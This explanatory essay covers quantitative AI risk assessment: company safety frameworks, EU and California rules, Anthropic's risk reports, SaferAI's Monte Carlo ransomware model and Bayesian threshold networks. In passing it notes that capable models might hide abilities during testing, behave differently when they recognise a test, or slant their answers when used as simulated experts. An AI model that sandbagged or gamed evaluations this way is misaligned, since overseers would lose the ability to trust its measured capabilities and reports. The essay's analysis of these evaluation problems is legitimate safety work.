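At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors, so a company could comply without estimating a probability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that 11 companies have followed Anthropic in adopting a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and that these frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

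The EU's rules come closest to requiring a risk assessment of the kind NASA adopted. Its AI Act places extra duties on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet those duties. Companies that sign the code agree to model how each systemic risk could arise and to use the results in designing their tests. They also agree to estimate each risk's likelihood and severity (encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). However, the code accepts qualitative estimates, such as "moderate," as well as numerical ones.

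California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. To count as a catastrophe under the law, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The law sets no numerical limit on the probability of such an incident. Companies must explain the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but they choose those thresholds themselves.

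Complying with these rules does not show that the risk is acceptable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, drew on the EU code and SB 53 to write a template framework for companies, but warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels" (METR, 2025).

### Company frameworks and risk reports

In April 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a criticism of AI companies' safety frameworks by Collman, Rogero and Brewer. They examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards or described a process for producing probabilities. xAI's draft did set limits, but on its model's benchmark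 scores rather than on risk.

They mainly objected that the companies listed dangers they could foresee but did not estimate the total risk, including the risk from dangers they had missed. The frameworks also did not allow enough for the chance that tests would miss a dangerous ability. Unlike a shuttle part, a capable model might hide an ability during testing.

Collman and colleagues cited NASA as an organization that often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the limits that would make it stop. NASA does not always do this, and it refused to put a number on the risk of Artemis II. But their argument for numbers does not depend on NASA. They wrote that even a rough guess is useful, because a 20 percent chance of disaster and a 0.2 percent chance have very different practical implications. They expected critics to attack any figures the companies published, and considered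 this a reason to publish them.

The best answer to this is probably Koessler and colleagues' earlier point that unreliable estimates can mislead and invite manipulation. That is a good reason not to base release decisions solely on an estimate, but a weaker reason not to publish one, especially if its uncertainty is included.

Anthropic has since met part of the criticism. It published a pilot report on the risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4 acting on goals its developers did not intend (Anthropic, 2025). The company's current policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. The four thresholds in the policy's main table still describe what AI systems can do or how people use them, rather than the probability of harm.

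Capability thresholds have also proved harder to apply than their supporters hoped. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would like. This weakens the main practical argument for preferring capability thresholds to risk estimates.

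The 2026 policy is looser in another respect. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The company now says it cannot promise to follow its recommendations for the whole industry if other developers do not, because a careful developer that paused might leave the lead to careless ones. It may justify going ahead partly on the grounds that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, but its board and an independent trust must approve if this argument plays a major role. GovAI thought it better to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments the company would not follow. But Koessler and colleagues had warned in 2024 that this reasoning could lead each company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

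Anthropic says its Risk Reports "quantify risk," which brings it closer than the frameworks of 2025 to publishing estimates, but it has stated its main conclusions in words. The February 2026 report rated the catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development as "very low." METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report, with access to some unpublished material, and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion. One problem was a survey about how people used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticized the survey's sample size and question framing, and said it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

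In August, Anthropic raised its rating for a different danger, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low." It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can't tell from these ratings alone whether the company thought the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

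## How numerical AI risk models work and where they are disputed

A rating such as "very low" would be more informative if it stood for a stated range of probabilities. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) proposed a method that produces such ratings. Their method keeps PRA's search for paths to harm but does not rely on failure rates for individual parts. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known functions and failure rates. Developers also keep retraining AI systems, and a capable system may fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compared the task to modeling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation."

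### From a system's abilities to a band of risk

Assessors using this method start with an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its tools and access, and the areas of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from these characteristics to possible harms, and backward from serious harms to whatever would make them possible. They then estimate how likely and severe each harm is, using test results, experience with similar systems and expert judgment.

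Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the formula that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose an assessor puts these at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. The product is 1 in 1,000, and the assessor picks the band of odds that contains it. Combining that band with a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, gives one of ten risk levels. A workbook then compiles the risk levels and their supporting evidence and assumptions into a report card.

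The bands are wide, on the scale of orders of magnitude. Wide bands suit the evidence because an assessor who can't defend 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 2,000 may still be able to rule out 1 in 10. But a risk can triple without leaving its band.

### From test scores to dollars

Murray and Barrett work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that has developed a more detailed, scenario-based calculation. For one type of attack, it estimates

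yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Analysts choose scenarios by combining a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a method. They first use records and case studies to estimate the four factors for a world without useful AI. Next they pick indicators of AI ability, usually scores on standard tests, and ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score. A computer then draws values from the experts' ranges many thousands of times and multiplies them, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The output is a distribution of yearly harm, which shows, for example, the chance that damage exceeds $1 billion.

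*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of them, ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees, in which criminals steal and lock a company's data and demand payment.

The baseline estimate starts with about 700 criminal groups and narrows these to 10 according to size, targets and methods, with a plausible range of 1 to 40 groups. Each group makes an estimated 200 attempts a year. An attempt has to succeed at nine uncertain steps. Each step is at least 50 percent likely to work, but the chance that all nine work is only 6.4 percent. A successful attack costs the victim about $800,000, mostly for recovery. Multiplying these figures gives 128 successful attacks and $102 million in damage a year.

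They then considered two levels of AI. One was the best available in October 2025, which could complete 55 percent of the tasks on the Cybench test and 12.5 percent on a harder test, BountyBench. The other could complete the hardest tasks on both. Because expert time is expensive, the team also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, give estimates as five simulated security specialists. The table uses their most likely values for each factor.

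| | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that completes the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success (steps multiplied) | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Cost per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Yearly harm, by simple multiplication | $102 million | $258 million | $590 million |
| Yearly harm, peak of the simulation | – | $103 million | $196 million |
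| Yearly harm, 5th to 95th percentile | – | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

Murray and colleagues' $102 million baseline and simulated $103 million with AI assistance can't be compared directly to measure AI's effect. The baseline is the product of the most likely values for each factor, while $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. Multiplying the AI-assisted values in the same way as the baseline gives about $258 million, or 2.5 times as much. This comparison is still rough, because the most likely values of separate factors don't combine into the most likely total, but it shows that the largest part of the increase comes from a better chance of success, with smaller contributions from the other factors.

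The range matters more than either figure. With the AI of October 2025, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom.

### Where the experts disagreed

The team invited 43 cybersecurity specialists to estimate AI's effect on this scenario, and nine took part. For each factor and each level of AI, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each specialist gave 50 such sets of numbers. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their answers.

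The human experts expected AI to increase the damage much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as much. Estimates differed most for quantities, such as the number of attackers, and the differences grew as the AI became more capable. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that was good at programming would help criminals negotiate a ransom. One specialist apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure a third its size.

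The simulated experts' estimates were closer together, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the same AI model produced them all. Their estimates of harm were sometimes lower for a more capable AI. In two of the nine scenarios, the estimates implied that the AI of 2025 had reduced the risk, partly because they replaced the baseline's wide, lopsided ranges with narrower ones.

Murray and colleagues advised against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They also assumed that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve. Their calculation therefore estimates how much damage the AI could add if nobody responded, which is useful for deciding where safeguards are needed but is not a forecast.

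### Networks for setting thresholds

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) start with the threshold that a company or regulator wants to monitor. They break it into variables and connect these in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence others. Each variable has several possible states, and analysts estimate how likely each state is given the states of the variables that influence it.

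A network with two variables shows the calculation. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that an AI model can write expert-quality phishing messages, which trick people into giving away information. If it can, the chance of a sharp rise in attacks is 50 percent, and if it can't, 10 percent. The overall chance of a sharp rise is then

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26

If tests show that the model can write such messages, the chance rises to 50 percent. Analysts can also use the network to infer causes from effects. If they see a sharp rise in attacks before testing the model, the chance that it can write such messages goes from 40 percent to 77 percent (0.20 / 0.26).

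A full network would have many more variables. For phishing, Jackson and colleagues suggest how realistic the messages are, how well attackers can personalize them, how automated the attacks are, how many there are and how strong the countermeasures are. The evidence would come from tests, incident data and expert judgment. In one experiment they cite, 54 percent of people clicked on a link in messages from an automated system, about the same as for messages from human experts and far above the 12 percent for ordinary phishing.

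The model gives a probability for each state of the threshold, such as low, medium, high or intolerable. Analysts can also change one input at a time to see which ability or defense matters most. Someone must still decide what counts as intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues describe as a question for society. Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set that limit, as would Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*.

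SaferAI also represents its scenarios as Bayesian networks, but each one traces a single kind of attack through to the resulting financial loss. The threshold network combines many influences, including defenses, to answer a broader question. This makes it hard to fill in, because a variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations.

### What the models leave out

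*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. Developers of all three methods helped write the report, so many of its criticisms come from people who want the models to work.

The most basic objection is that nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose AI system could cause harm. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that a safety assessment needs a defined setting in which the system will operate. A reactor has one, but a chatbot that millions of people use for different purposes does not. Wisakanto and colleagues respond by searching category by category, which should turn up more dangers than a list of familiar ones but can't show that all of them have been found.

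Participants at the workshop suggested that many current risk models in effect give a lower bound on risk. If the scenarios a company has listed already exceed its risk limit, it has reason to hold the AI model back, whatever else is missing, but a total below the limit doesn't show that the AI model is safe. The margin that Benjamin and colleagues proposed for NASA was meant to cover the risk from missing scenarios, but they could derive it from the histories of earlier rockets, and AI has no comparable set of completed programs.

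Another objection is that attackers, defenders and AI systems all adapt, while most of the models describe a fixed sequence of steps. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, made a broader version of this argument in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). She argued that accidents in complex systems often happen even when every part works as specified, and that engineers should study how a system loses control rather than how likely each part is to fail. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Its sensors and software worked as specified, but the software probably treated a signal from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines too early.

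Modelers can add time and defenders' reactions to their calculations, or simulate attackers and defenders as separate agents. Jackson and colleagues warn that this adds many more uncertain inputs. Modelers could instead keep the models simple and replace them often, but workshop participants doubted that the field had enough people and money to do this. Leveson's method may be better for designing safeguards, since analysts can use it to look for missing controls without estimating a probability for each failure. But it doesn't measure how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place, so it can't replace a numerical estimate when a company decides whether to release an AI system.

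### Shared causes and imperfect tests

Most current models also treat their inputs as independent, as NASA did with the two O-rings, but an AI system that helps with one step of an attack will probably help with others.

The SaferAI team partly addresses this problem by asking experts to estimate the chance that each step succeeds, given the AI's test score and success at the previous step. Each run of the simulation also draws all its values from the same expert, so a pessimistic expert's estimates stay together. Modeling every connection would be much harder, because five inputs have 10 possible pairs, ten inputs have 45, and experts may know even less about the connections than about the inputs.

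The test scores are a weaker part of these models. The ransomware model uses Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, to estimate AI's effect on the size of ransom payments, although the team acknowledges that Cybench scores probably have little to do with payment size. AI systems may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and developers may train them to do well on particular tests.

A more direct method is an uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without AI. But researchers can't recruit a government's hackers for a realistic study of espionage, and they can't study an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Experts therefore have to estimate how test scores translate into real harm. Jackson and colleagues think that much of the reliance on expert judgment compensates for poor tests, and that better tests are as important as better ways of questioning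 experts. This seems right, because combining opinions, however carefully, can't supply evidence that none of the experts has.

### Checking the estimates

Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Workshop participants did not resolve this problem, but they suggested partial checks. Analysts can test one part of a model at a time, measure how much changing an input affects the result, and compare several models based on different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but still show the same safeguard reducing it most.

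These checks can expose a fragile model, but a stable model may still be wrong, because models that all leave out the same danger can give similar results.

The ransomware baseline allows a better check. The SaferAI team calculated that if every ransomware criminal earned as much as those in its scenario, worldwide ransom payments would be about $600 million a year. That is reasonably close to the $813 million that one firm recorded for 2024. The comparison supports the order of magnitude of the ransom estimate, but not the estimate of AI's effect.

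Future losses could test that estimate too, if analysts can separate AI's contribution from other causes. An industry group counted about four times as many phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as in the same quarter of 2020. Those counts don't show how much of the growth came from AI, and AI chatbots were not yet in wide use when the period began. As more criminals use AI, it will also become harder to find attacks made without it for comparison.

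Koessler and colleagues worry that companies will be tempted to produce low estimates. The same concern applies here, because a company can be slightly optimistic about many of a model's dozens of uncertain inputs. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation and disclosure rules that give different audiences different levels of detail. Publishing the inputs also helps, because critics of the ransomware model can propose another value for the number of criminal groups or the chance of success, which they can't do with a rating of "low."

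Using AI models as experts raises a related problem, because the estimates then come from the same kind of system whose risks are being estimated. A more capable model might recognize the purpose of the questions and slant its answers. Human experts can be biased too, but they don't all share one model's training.

### Misuse paths and human extinction

All of these difficulties are greater when estimating the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that there are three ways to arrive at a probability. Insurers use the frequency of past events, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from well-tested physics. Where neither is possible, people rely on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction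 from AI are based only on such judgment.

A forecaster's excellent record on elections or wars shows that they can tell a 20 percent chance from a 60 percent chance, but reveals little about whether they can tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among forecasters with strong records was 0.38 percent, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should not use such estimates to justify restrictive policies.

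Their argument is a strong reason not to treat any of these figures as a measurement, but a weaker reason to set the danger aside. A government that ignores a risk because it lacks a reliable number is in practice treating the probability as close to zero. Governments can still favor measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support.

The ransomware model falls between their categories. Its baseline comes largely from the frequency and cost of past attacks, while its estimate of AI's effect comes from expert judgment. But that judgment concerns a specified kind of crime over a single year, so experts can learn from their errors. Biological attacks are harder to model because so few have occurred, although Murray and colleagues note that the rarity of such attacks in recent years at least puts an upper limit on the baseline.

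An extinction estimate would have to cover many paths, including some that nobody has described, as well as people's responses over decades. SaferAI's nine scenarios measure economic damage from particular crimes, so adding them up would not produce such an estimate. Even a perfect estimate of that damage would leave the probability of extinction almost as uncertain as before.
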